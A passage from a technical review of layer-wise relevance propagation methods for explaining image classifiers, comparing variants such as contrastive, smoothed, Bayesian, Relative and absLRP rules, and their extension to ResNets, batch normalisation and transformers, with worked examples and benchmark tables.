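| SSM | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Pixel-flipping | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Entropy | 0.10 | 0.3 |

On VGG-16, γ = 0.3 scored best on pixel-flipping, though Maess and colleagues describe this setting as stable but poor at separating classes. This fits the suspicion that removing pixels from pictures of single objects doesn't penalise heatmaps for being insensitive to class. Maess and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from any one measure.

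The SSM's best value for LRP on VGG-16 is also low in absolute terms, at 1.24 against a maximum of about 32 for 1,000 classes. By the SSM's definition, this means the squares of the other 999 singular values add up to only about 54% of σ_1². So even at the preferred setting, the matrix is mostly one shared pattern repeated. Integrated gradients scored 1.26 and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 1.31, so LRP had no advantage on this measure.

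### Subtracting what other classes share

If the heatmaps for two classes are nearly the same, subtracting one from the other leaves what distinguishes them. Gu and colleagues' contrastive LRP computes

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

where R is the ordinary z+ heatmap for the chosen class and R_dual is a heatmap for its opposite, such as "not a zebra". They construct the opposite in two ways. CLRP1 spreads the class's score evenly over all the other classes. CLRP2 keeps the class but reverses the sign of its weights in the last layer. In the photographs with zebras and elephants, both versions highlighted only the animal in question.

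Gu and colleagues also covered the most relevant point of each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a 9 × 9 patch and measured how far the activation for the correct class fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP, z+ rule | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| CLRP1 | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| CLRP2 | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |

The gain over ordinary LRP is clear on AlexNet but small on VGG-16. Guided backpropagation did best on VGG-16 even though it is class-insensitive, so this test mostly measures how well a method finds the main object.

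Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, object to CLRP1's even spread, because most of the penalty goes to classes that have nothing to do with the image. Their method starts the backward pass with the derivatives of the class's softmax probability with respect to the logits. If y_t is the probability of the chosen class and y_n that of another class, the starting relevances are

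y_t · (1 − y_t) for the chosen class and −y_t · y_n for each other class

If the network assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "zebra", 0.3 to "elephant" and 0.1 to "horse", the heatmap for "zebra" starts from 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06 for those classes. The penalty for "elephant" is three times the penalty for "horse", whereas CLRP1 would penalise them equally. With both methods, the starting values add up to zero.

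Iwana and colleagues tested the class with the second-highest probability, which is often a different object in the picture. They masked the most relevant patch for that class in VGG-16's input and measured the change in the class's probability. Softmax-gradient LRP lowered the probability most at every patch size. With ordinary LRP, masking the patch raised the probability, which suggests the patch lay on the main object. Because probabilities add up to one, hiding part of the main object raises the probability of every other class, so the test suits a method that subtracts the other classes. Even so, it is the most direct evidence that a z+ heatmap can point to the wrong object. Softmax-gradient LRP did poorly when the object filled the whole image, and when it was so minor that the other classes overwhelmed it.

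Neither method conserves relevance. The relevances add up to about zero before negative values are set to zero, and afterwards their sum has no fixed relation to the logit. The heatmaps also show what supports "zebra" more than the alternatives, rather than everything that supports "zebra", so evidence that zebras share with horses can disappear. Sixt and colleagues add that subtraction doesn't undo the convergence. In the example with columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), the two heatmaps differ by 0.00032 after five layers, and normalising the colours makes that difference look as strong as any other heatmap.

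Maess and colleagues mention a contrast that keeps a meaningful total. Starting from one class's logit and the negative of another's explains the difference between the logits, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the small network, this difference is 5 − (−1) = 6, and it simplifies to 6x_1 − 6x_2. For the image (2, 1), the rules give:

| Rules | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Sum |
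|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 in both layers | 12 | −6 | 6 |
| LRP-0 above, z+ rule below | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| z+ rule in both layers | 4.67 | 1.33 | 6 |

All three conserve the difference, but only LRP-0 shows that pixel 2 counts against the first class. Subtraction can remove a pattern that the classes share, but it can't restore negative evidence that the z+ rule discarded in lower layers.

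## Averaging, filtering and rescaling relevance

Other remedies for unstable heatmaps average many of them, limit extreme values or replace the denominator in the LRP formula.

### Averaging over noisy images

SmoothLRP adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes a heatmap for each copy and averages the heatmaps. It does not change the propagation rule. Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, in *SmoothLRP*, used 50 copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05.

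Averaging softens the jump that occurs when a ReLU switches. In the small network from the earlier sections, with f = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + 2·ReLU(x_1 − x_2), the second neuron, h_2, is active for the image (1.01, 1) and inactive for (1, 1.01). With that much noise on both pixels, h_2 is active in about 56% of the copies of the first image and 44% of the copies of the second. The long-run averages are therefore similar:

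| Method | Image (1.01, 1) | Image (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3.03 and −1 | 1 and 1.01 |
| LRP-0 averaged over noise | 2.16 and −0.08 | 1.92 and 0.14 |

With only 50 copies, each of these averages has a standard error of about 0.14, so the averages from two runs on the same image can differ about as much as the averages for the two images. The averages also add up to the mean logit of the noisy copies (2.08 for the first image) rather than the image's own logit (2.03). Averaging also hides the effect of pixel 2, whose averaged relevance is close to zero even though setting the pixel to zero raises the logit by about 1 in both images.

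Raulf and colleagues compared heatmaps by eye, which doesn't measure stability or faithfulness. When they tested VGG-16 on a photograph of a castle, smoothing reduced the noise of every LRP version they tried, including epsilon-LRP, but they describe the improvements as minor. They then applied smoothing to a composite on 300 ImageNet photographs. Background noise fell in almost all of them, and in some the focus moved to a different part of the picture. Six people who chose between the smoothed and unsmoothed heatmaps tended to prefer the unsmoothed ones where these showed many edges and details, which smoothing often reduced.

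Fifty noisy copies may also be too few for epsilon-LRP. Based on Binder and colleagues' revised figures for gradient × input on ResNet-50, epsilon-LRP with a tiny epsilon might need 30 to 70 times as many copies as the z+ rule for an equally stable average.

Variation between the heatmaps of noisy copies can help detect images altered to fool a network. Raulf and colleagues altered photographs slightly to make VGG-16 misclassify them, then computed epsilon-LRP heatmaps (ε = 10⁻⁹) for noisy copies of the altered and ordinary images. Relevance varied more between copies of the altered images. A threshold on this variance caught 138 of 253 altered images, but Raulf and colleagues don't report how many ordinary images it would wrongly flag. Turning the most variable pixels white, 1,000 at a time, restored the correct label for 44 of the 138.

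### Averaging over sampled networks

Bayesian LRP keeps the image fixed and varies the network. A Bayesian neural network is a collection of networks whose weights come from a probability distribution fitted to the training data. Its prediction and heatmap are both averages over networks sampled from that distribution.

*Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti, 2021) argues that averaging relevance across sampled networks removes relevance that the training data never determined. Suppose a corner pixel is zero in every training image. Training doesn't determine its weight, so five sampled networks might give it weights of 0.8, −0.5, 0.3, −0.7 and 0.1. If an attacker brightens the pixel, each network assigns it some relevance, but the average is zero. Carbone and colleagues prove a general version of this result for changes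 that move an image away from the training data. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and unlimited data.

They measure stability by the overlap between the most relevant pixels before and after an attack:

overlap = number of pixels in the top k% of both heatmaps / number of pixels in the top k%

On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, the overlap for ordinary networks was very low, even when the attack failed to change the predicted class. Bayesian networks' heatmaps were considerably more stable. Part of the difference could come from weaker attacks on the Bayesian networks, because the attacks follow the gradient, which also averages out across the sampled networks. The overlap measure ranks pixels by absolute relevance, so a pixel whose relevance goes from −1 to 1 can count as unchanged.

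Unlike SmoothLRP, this remedy requires a different kind of network. The average heatmap explains the collection's prediction, so it doesn't help explain a single trained network already in use. Raulf and colleagues judged the two methods comparable on the castle photograph, which favours SmoothLRP because it is simpler.

### Limiting extreme values

After each layer of the backward pass, amplitude filtering changes any relevances whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. One type of filter reduces them to the threshold, and another sets them to zero. In the 2019 stroke study, such filtering greatly increased how much of the brain scan the z+ heatmaps covered.

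Tjoa and Guan later analysed why this could work, assuming that a correct relevance exists for every pixel. If a fraction p of the values in a layer have large errors, the average error is

(1 − p) · (average small error) + p · (average large error)

In a ReLU network, the second term has no upper limit because activations have none. Limiting values to a threshold caps the term. A lower threshold gives a tighter cap but alters more correct values. Tjoa and Guan recommend filtering at every layer, since errors otherwise spread to more neurons as relevance moves back toward the input.

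However, a filter treats large relevances the same way whether they are artefacts or strong evidence. Clipping at a threshold of 2 changes the relevances 10, −9.98 and 1.5 to 2, −2 and 1.5. Their sum only falls from 1.52 to 1.5, because the two extreme values were nearly cancelling portions of one neuron's relevance. But if the values are 10, 1 and 1.5, clipping reduces their sum from 12.5 to 4.5 and may remove the main reason for the prediction. The filter that sets large values to zero also creates a jump at the threshold, since it keeps a relevance of 1.99 but removes one of 2.01.

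Tjoa and Guan found evidence that extreme values aren't always errors. They trained four networks on handwritten digits and tracked the ratio between the average relevance above a threshold and the average below it. If large values were errors, this ratio should fall as the network improves. It fell in one network, rose slightly in another and rose clearly in the other two. For those last two, they tried the opposite filter, which doubles every value above 50% or 70% of the layer's maximum, and the heatmaps seemed to have less noise outside the digit.

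They judged this by eye and assumed that relevance belongs on the digit, although blank areas can be evidence too. They also say they didn't set out to show a measurable improvement. The right filter may differ between networks, so a user would need to know what a correct heatmap looks like before choosing a filter. Neither study compared the filters with epsilon-LRP.

### Dividing by the number of inputs

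Relative LRP starts from the small-denominator explanation of noisy heatmaps. Nyiri and Gibaru replace the pre-activation in the denominator with n_k, the number of inputs to neuron k. In a fully connected layer, the rule is

R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / n_k) · R_k

It has no epsilon or other setting to choose. For the image (2, 1), the small network gives:

| Rule | Relevance of h_1 and h_2 | Relevance of pixels 1 and 2 |
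|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 and 2 | 6 and −1 |
| Relative LRP | 7.5 and 5 | 12.5 and 1.25 |

The rule removes the jump because a neuron near its threshold has little relevance, and the rule no longer divides that relevance by the neuron's small pre-activation. The pixel relevances are about (1.04, 1.01) for the image (1.01, 1) and (1.01, 1.02) for the image (1, 1.01). But pixel 2 now has positive relevance for all three images, even though setting it to zero would raise the logit in each case.

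The sign changes because each neuron passes on its relevance multiplied by its pre-activation and divided by n_k. The neuron h_1, with a pre-activation of 3, passes on 1.5 times what it receives, and h_2, with a pre-activation of 1, passes on half. This amplifies the relevance of strongly active neurons at every layer.

Nyiri and Gibaru describe the rule as conserving relevance up to a factor. This condition is very weak because any heatmap with a nonzero sum can be rescaled so that its sum equals the logit. The factor also varies between images. The pixel relevances sum to 2.75 times the logit for (2, 1) and 2.25 times the logit for (1, 2), so the strengths of two heatmaps aren't comparable.

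Relative LRP's heatmap also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Multiplying the weights into h_2 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged. LRP-0 still gives 6 and −1, but Relative LRP's scores change to 57.5 and −21.25, which reverses the sign of pixel 2's score.

Nyiri and Gibaru compared Relative LRP with other LRP rules by keeping only the most relevant part of each image, blacking out the rest and checking whether the network still recognised the image. On photographs of cats and dogs, keeping 15% of the input values gave an accuracy of 81% with Relative LRP and at most 62% with the other rules. On 2,000 synthetic images from 1,000 classes, keeping the top 25% of pixels under epsilon-LRP gave VGG networks an accuracy of only about 2.5%. This was the worst result, and they dropped epsilon-LRP from the later comparisons.

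This test penalises scattered pixels heavily, because isolated dots on black are unlike anything in the training data. So Epsilon-LRP might score badly even if many of its dots marked pixels that the network had used. The poor score still matters to anyone who wants to interpret individual pixels.

### Weighing neurons by absolute magnitude

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* that the z+ rule ignores the absolute size of a neuron's contributions. Their rule, absLRP, takes this into account.

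They illustrate the problem with two networks that each add up two hidden neurons. The first hidden neuron computes 2x_1 − x_2 in both networks. The second computes −x_1 + 2x_2 in network A and −5x_1 + 6x_2 in network B. When both inputs are 1, every hidden neuron has the value 1 and both networks output 2. After scaling so that the absolute values add up to 1, the relevances of the two inputs are:

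| Rule | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| z+ rule | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| absLRP | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 |
| LRP-0 (calculated) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.375 and 0.625 |

The z+ rule does not reveal the difference between the networks, but absLRP and LRP-0 do. Epsilon-LRP also reveals it at any epsilon, because all the hidden neurons have the same pre-activation. In network B, LRP-0 gives input 1 a negative relevance, while absLRP gives it 0.25. If the hidden neurons are ReLUs, setting that input to zero raises the output from 2 to 6, so the negative sign is right and absLRP's positive value is misleading.

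Vukadin and colleagues tested absLRP with VGG, ResNet50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet and Pascal VOC, and report a clear advantage over existing methods. They also designed the metric, Global Attribution Evaluation, which combines faithfulness, robustness and localisation into one score. They are right that researchers lack an agreed way to combine such measures, but any single score depends on how its designers weight the parts. Theirs also rewards contrast between classes, and absLRP uses contrastive propagation to find the important parts of an image, so the score probably suits absLRP. A comparison by other researchers on separate measures would be stronger evidence.

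### LRP as the conserved flow closest to a reference

The previous rules all respond to a criticism of an existing formula. In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri published a more general derivation, in which relevance is a flow running backwards through the network's connections. Every hidden neuron must pass on exactly what it receives, and biases count as extra inputs. Many flows satisfy this condition, so Gibaru and Nyiri choose the one closest to a reference flow taken from the forward pass.

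"Closest" refers to how each neuron divides its relevance. If a neuron gives its inputs the shares q_j and the reference shares are r_j, the distance between them is the relative entropy

Σ_j q_j · ln(q_j / r_j)

The distance is zero when the shares equal the reference shares and positive otherwise. For h_1 and the image (2, 1), the contributions are 2 and 1, so the reference shares are 2/3 and 1/3. An even split has a distance of about 0.06 from them. The total distance is the sum of these values over all neurons, each weighted by the relevance passing through it.

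Nothing stops every neuron from copying its reference shares exactly. The smallest total distance is therefore always zero, and only one conserved flow reaches it. That flow is an LRP rule, and which one depends on the reference:

| Reference | Rule |
|---|---|
| All contributions, with their signs | LRP-0 |
| Positive contributions only | z+ rule |
| Positive and negative contributions, each side scaled to a fixed share | αβ-rule |

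The ordinary distance formula can fail when some contributions are negative. The contributions to h_2 are 2 and −1, which give shares of 2 and −1. Comparing the split 2/3 and 1/3 with these shares, ignoring signs inside the logarithm, gives a distance of −1.1, which is lower than the 0 for a perfect match. Gibaru and Nyiri avoid this by scaling the absolute values to add up to 1 before comparing them, and by requiring the signs to match.

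The result puts the rules in a common framework but doesn't justify any of them, since choosing the reference amounts to choosing the rule. Gibaru and Nyiri acknowledge that their theorem doesn't determine which reference to use or guarantee a faithful heatmap. Epsilon-LRP doesn't fit the framework because it absorbs relevance. It would fit if epsilon were treated as another extra input, like a bias, but Gibaru and Nyiri don't do this. For future work, they suggest replacing exact conservation with an adjustable penalty.

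### New rules from the same principle

Gibaru and Nyiri also modify the αβ-rule, which with α = 2 can double the relevance of neurons that have no negative contributions. Their version, LRPN, uses the z+ rule at those neurons. In one example with an output of 6, the inputs receive a relevance of 18 under the usual rule and 6 under LRPN.

LRPN also lets α vary between neurons. One variant sets α to the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, and assigns the remaining share, as positive relevance, to the inputs that contributed negatively. For the image (2, 1), h_2 has an activation of 1 and the layer's maximum is 3, so pixel 1 gets a third of h_2's relevance and pixel 2 gets two-thirds. The final relevances are 2.67 and 2.33. Pixel 2 therefore looks like substantial evidence for the class, even though it reduced h_2's activation.

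LRP works from the top down, so it fixes each neuron's relevance before using any contributions below that neuron. Sinkhorn propagation instead adjusts the whole network at once, comparing the relevance on every connection with the forward contribution there. Suppose one input contributes 1 to each of two hidden neurons, which contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5. The forward contributions are not a conserved flow, because the first hidden neuron has 1 coming in and 4 going out. LRP sends 4 through the first neuron and 1 through the second, which matches the 4 to 1 ratio in the upper layer but not the 1 to 1 ratio in the lower layer. Sinkhorn propagation arrives at the geometric mean of the two ratios, 2 to 1, and sends 3.33 through the first neuron and 1.67 through the second.

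To compute this, it gives each neuron v a positive number φ_v and sets the flow on the connection from u to v to

contribution of u to v × φ_v / φ_u

The inputs keep φ = 1. The program goes through the other neurons repeatedly, setting each neuron's φ so that its inflow equals its outflow while the other φ values stay fixed. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that this converges to the unique closest flow. In the example, φ ends at 3.33 and 1.67 for the hidden neurons and 2.78 for the output.

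Like Relative LRP, this method depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Multiplying the first hidden neuron's incoming weight by 9 and dividing its outgoing weight by 9 leaves the network's output unchanged but raises the flow through that neuron from 3.33 to 4.29. LRP would send 4 through it in both cases. This method's standard version uses only positive contributions. Another version, SRP₁, adds negative contributions as counter-evidence.

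### What the new rules achieved on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri applied each rule to every layer of VGG-16. They measured faithfulness by blurring patches of 16 × 16 pixels, once from most to least relevant and once in the reverse order. A larger gap between the two curves indicates a more faithful heatmap. For localisation, they measured the share of absolute relevance that fell on the animal in pictures of cats and dogs. For class sensitivity, they ranked the pixels by absolute relevance for each of the two highest-scoring classes and compared the rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same.

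| Rule | Share of logit left to biases | Faithfulness | Relevance on the animal | Rank correlation, first and second class | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| z+ rule | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| LRPN, α = 2 | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| LRPN, α by activation | 10% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Sinkhorn propagation | 9% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 | 22 |
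| SRP₁ | 40% | 0.427 | 0.820 | 1.00 | 93 |
| Random heatmap | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – | – |

Epsilon-LRP was not tested, but the results in the LRP-0 row should also apply to it when epsilon is tiny. On average, LRP-0 assigned 92% of the logit to the biases and only 8% to the pixels. Half of the relevance in its heatmaps was negative, and positive and negative values alternated from pixel to pixel.

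Judging by the faithfulness score, summing relevance over regions does little to fix these heatmaps. Even with relevance summed over patches of 256 pixels, LRP-0 barely beat a random order, because its values mostly cancelled and left little signal. In the 2015 comparison on photographs, however, epsilon-LRP lowered the score slightly more than any other method. That study used different networks, replaced patches with noise instead of blurring them, and included ε = 100, any of which could explain the disagreement.

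The new rules offer little improvement over the z+ rule. LRPN with α = 2 put more relevance on the animal than the z+ rule did and was equally faithful. Sinkhorn propagation followed edges and textures, was less faithful and took over 100 times as long. SRP₁ came close to the z+ rule's faithfulness but took over 500 times as long.

Like the z+ rule, the new rules all gave almost the same pixel ranking for the second class as for the first. Gibaru and Nyiri explain that under these rules the class affects only the output layer, while LRP-0 uses derivatives that differ by class throughout the network. This result fits the rank-one argument for non-negative rules. It also shows that allowing some negative relevance, as SRP₁ and LRPN with α = 2 do, isn't enough to make the rankings differ much between classes.

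The correlation of 0.76 doesn't prove that LRP-0 separates classes well, since noise also lowers a correlation. The two highest-scoring classes may also be similar breeds or objects that share much of their evidence. But a correlation of 1.00 means the rankings are almost identical. The experiment included no composites.

### A direct measurement of the jumps

The same study is one of the few to measure how switching neurons affect real heatmaps. Gibaru and Nyiri added noise to 40 photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.00001, far less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The logit hardly changed, but the noise switched 176 of VGG-16's 13.6 million ReLUs, about one in 77,000, and changed which input was largest in 2,785 max-pooling blocks.

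| Rule | Change in the heatmap (median) |
|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1.5% |
| LRPN, α by activation | 0.11% |
| LRPN, α = 2 | 0.073% |
| z+ rule | 0.06% |

The LRP-0 heatmaps changed 25 times as much as the z+ heatmaps. A change of 1.5% would be invisible in print, but it is large for noise this faint. The experiment doesn't show how much a larger epsilon would have helped.

Gibaru and Nyiri also prove that relevances under the z+ rule don't jump when a single ReLU switches. Under LRPN with α = 2, they can still jump if the switching neuron supplies the first negative contribution to a neuron above it. In one example from the paper, the relevances of three inputs change from 6, 2 and 2 to 22, −16 and 4.

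Max pooling can still make the heatmap from any of these rules jump if the largest activation in a block gets all the relevance. The z+ heatmap barely changed when ReLUs computed the larger of two pixels, but it jumps if a max-pooling neuron computes the same function. Stability therefore depends on how the network computes its output as well as on the LRP rule.

### Costs and evidence compared

| Method | Change to the calculation | Evidence compared with epsilon-LRP or LRP-0 | Main cost |
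|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLRP | Averages heatmaps of noisy copies | Less visible noise; no stability scores | 50 heatmaps per image, fewer edges and details |
| Bayesian LRP | Averages heatmaps of sampled networks | More stable top pixels under attack, on small images | Needs a Bayesian network |
| Amplitude filtering | Limits, removes or amplifies large relevances | None | Can remove real evidence; breaks conservation |
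| Relative LRP | Divides by the number of inputs | Better recognition from the top pixels alone | Depends on how the network stores its weights |
| absLRP | Accounts for the absolute size of contributions | Advantage over existing methods on its inventors' own metric | Can give counter-evidence a positive sign |
| LRPN, α = 2 | Uses the z+ rule where a neuron lacks negative contributions | Faithfulness 0.431 against 0.053 | Almost no difference between classes |
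| Sinkhorn propagation | Fits all connections to the forward pass at once | Faithfulness 0.329 against 0.053 | 22 seconds per image; almost no difference between classes |

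## The epsilon rule in residual networks and transformers

The epsilon rule divides relevance among the inputs to a weighted sum, and it assumes that each layer feeds only the next one. Residual networks add activations from different depths, and transformers multiply activations together and divide them by quantities that depend on the image. Applying LRP to these networks requires choosing rules for the extra steps, and the choice can reverse the sign of a pixel's relevance.

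### Skip connections

A residual network, or ResNet, is a chain of blocks. ResNet-50 has 16 of them. In each block, a few convolutional layers compute a correction, and the block adds it to the block's input, which arrives through a skip connection. Most skip connections carry the input unchanged, but where a block shrinks the image, a small convolution resizes the input to match.

The epsilon rule can treat the addition as a neuron with two inputs and weights of 1. If the skip connection carries s and the convolutional branch carries m, the skip connection receives

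R_skip = s / (s + m + ε·sign(s + m)) · R

and the branch receives the same expression with m in the numerator. The shares become very large when s and m nearly cancel:

| Way of splitting | s = 3, m = −1, R = 2 | s = 5, m = −4.99, R = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 and −1 | 10 and −9.98 |
| Epsilon-LRP, ε = 0.1 | 2.86 and −0.95 | 0.91 and −0.91 |
| Equal halves | 1 and 1 | 0.01 and 0.01 |
| By absolute size | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.01 and 0.01 |

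Large shares are sometimes harmless. If the branch computes −0.998 times the value on the skip connection, both shares return to the same activation and add up to 0.02. But the branch usually contains a 3 × 3 convolution, which spreads its share of −9.98 over neighbouring positions, while the skip connection's share of 10 stays in place. If the ReLU after the addition outputs zero, both shares vanish, as they did for the neuron h_2 in the small network. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) also points out that the two shares can become very large while their total stays correct, and normalises them to prevent this.

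Some code determines how relevance is divided at a residual addition without the user noticing. If a program uses the ordinary gradient step for the addition, it sends the full relevance down both paths, because the derivative of a sum with respect to each term is 1. The total relevance then doubles at every block and grows 65,536-fold over 16 blocks. Every path through the network gains the same factor, so after the colours are normalised, the heatmap is identical to one produced by splitting relevance into equal halves.

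Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, compared equal halves with splitting by absolute size on ResNet-50, using the z+ rule in the other layers. Their score adds pixels to a blank image from most to least relevant, measures the average probability of the class, and subtracts the average when the same pixels are removed in that order. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs the results were:

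| Skip connections that receive relevance | Equal halves | By absolute size |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that change the size | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| All | 0.517 | 0.545 |

Sending relevance through every skip connection and splitting it by absolute size worked best, but the differences are small. Rounding the finished heatmap to eight levels mattered more, raising the score from 0.376 to 0.510. Ordinary LRP scored 0.011, and much of that gap therefore comes from something other than the skip connections. The comparison also left out the signed split that LRP-0 and the epsilon rule would use.

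*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) discusses splitting relevance by absolute size as an alternative to epsilon for a different type of image classifier. It notes that this split loses no relevance but discards the information in the signs. Under this split, the branch that lowered the sum from 3 to 2 gets positive relevance, as pixel 3 did in the linear classifier.

Blocks that shrink the image can add a visible pattern to the heatmap. The convolution on their skip connection typically reads only every second position in each direction, so three-quarters of the positions get no relevance through it. Nyiri and Gibaru attribute artefacts in published ResNet heatmaps mostly to how relevance returns to the larger grid. They also found artefacts when the two branches' contributions differed in magnitude, and they normalise both before adding them.

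### Batch normalisation and canonization

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's sum using statistics that the network collected during training. After training, these statistics are constants, and the layer computes

y = w · (x − μ) / √v + b

where μ and v are the stored mean and variance, and w and b are learned. This is a linear step plus a constant, so it can be merged with the convolution before it. The convolution's weights are multiplied by w/√v, and its bias b_L becomes (b_L − μ)·w/√v + b. Such rewriting is called canonization. It leaves the network's output unchanged for every image.

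It can still change the heatmap. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 3 and −1, which add up to 2, and that batch normalisation has μ = 4, v = 1, w = −1 and b = 0. The output is −(2 − 4) = 2. After merging, the contributions are −3 and 1, with a bias of 4. For a relevance of 2, the two inputs receive:

| Treatment of batch normalisation | LRP-0 | Epsilon-LRP, ε = 1 | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged with the convolution | −3 and 1 | −2 and 0.67 | 0 and 2 |
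| Separate layer with its own bias | −3 and 1 | −1.33 and 0.44 | undefined |
| Relevance passes through unchanged | 3 and −1 | 2 and −0.67 | 2 and 0 |

Setting the first input to zero would raise the output from 2 to 5, so that input's relevance should be negative. Passing relevance through unchanged, as Otsuki and colleagues do in their ResNet method, gives the wrong sign here because it leaves out the negative w.

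The first two rows agree for LRP-0 because it equals gradient × input, which depends only on the function the network computes. A large epsilon breaks this agreement because a separate layer has its own denominator and absorbs relevance once more. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same explanation. In ReLU networks, LRP-0 meets this requirement if the denominators include the biases, while a large epsilon and the z+ rule generally don't. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) makes this point about the z+ rule and merges batch normalisation into neighbouring layers. Canonization like this gives researchers a common form of the network to apply a rule to, but it doesn't make the rule invariant.

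*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) showed how to merge normalisation layers that come before or after the activation function. DenseNets are harder because a ReLU stands between the normalisation and the next convolution. Pahde moves the normalisation after the activation by replacing the ReLU with a function that has a different threshold. If the normalisation computes x − 2, the new function raises values below 2 to 2 and leaves the rest unchanged. Subtracting 2 afterwards then gives the original result.

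After the swap, an input of 1, which was inactive in the original network, enters the next layer as 2, and the bias cancels its contribution. The epsilon rule gives that input relevance even though a small change to it would have no effect on the output. In principle, this could also reintroduce the small-denominator jumps that occur with activation functions that aren't zero at zero.

### Measurements before and after canonization

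Pahde tested four networks on images from 50 ImageNet classes. The composite closest to epsilon-LRP used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the z+ rule in the convolutional ones. Its scores before and after canonization were:

| Network | Faithfulness | Relevance inside the object's box | Sensitivity to small image changes | Similarity to another class's heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
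| VGG-16 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.12 → 0.21 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

(Lower is better in the last two columns.)

Canonization put more relevance on the object in every network, but it made only the DenseNet heatmaps more stable. The sensitivity of the EfficientNet heatmaps rose by three-quarters. Canonization therefore doesn't reliably fix inconsistent heatmaps, although skipping it can make DenseNet heatmaps much less stable. Because the composite used the z+ rule in most layers, these figures don't show what canonization does to epsilon-LRP alone. Going by the algebra above, merging a convolution with the normalisation after it should make almost no difference when epsilon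 is tiny, provided the unmerged version includes the normalisation's constant in the denominator.

Pahde also varied the γ-rule's setting separately in four groups of layers in VGG-13, trying 1,296 combinations with and without canonization. Stability depended mainly on γ in the first three convolutional layers, and class sensitivity depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers. This supports the usual design of composites.

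### Why transformers need more rules

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In its attention layers, every token collects information from the others through a weighted average:

O_j = Σ_i A_ji · V_i

V_i, called the value of token i, is the information from that token, and A_ji is its weight for token j. The network computes these weights by multiplying a "query" vector from token j by a "key" vector from each token i, then applying softmax to the results, as a classifier does to turn logits into probabilities.

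The weights in a convolution are fixed after training, but A_ji depends on the image, so A_ji·V_i is a product of two activations. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, had already noted that LRP didn't cover such products, and proposed an extension for one type of normalisation in convolutional networks. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, poses a similar problem. It computes the mean and variance from each token during the forward pass, so it can't be merged into a neighbouring layer.

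Zimmermann and colleagues divide the solutions into two groups. Ali and colleagues proposed conservative propagation (CP-LRP) in 2022. It treats the attention weights as constants and sends relevance only through the values. AttnLRP also sends relevance through the softmax to the queries and keys. CP-LRP is simpler, but it can't show which parts of the image made the network attend to a particular patch.

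In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use the epsilon rule for linear layers, except in vision transformers, where they use the γ-rule because they found the epsilon rule's heatmaps too noisy. Relevance passes unchanged through activation functions that act on one number at a time. The remaining steps each have their own rule.

When two factors are multiplied, AttnLRP gives each half the relevance. If an attention weight of 0.25 multiplies a value of 8, the product is 2, and a relevance of 2 splits into 1 and 1. Gradient × input would give each factor 2, for a total of twice the product's relevance, while CP-LRP would assign all the relevance to the value. For the whole weighted average, AttnLRP first applies the epsilon rule to the sum, then splits each term's relevance equally between its weight and its value.

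**Softmax.** If x_i is an input to the softmax, s_i the corresponding output and R_i the relevance of that output, then the input receives

x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j)

For inputs of 2 and 0, softmax outputs about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the rule assigns 0.24 and 0 to the inputs, and the remaining 0.76 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss because softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the output doesn't come from the inputs. Methods that force the total to stay the same were often numerically unstable. But the rule's relevances can change when the same number is added to every input, even though the outputs don't. Adding 1 to both inputs here changes the relevances to 0.36 and −0.12.

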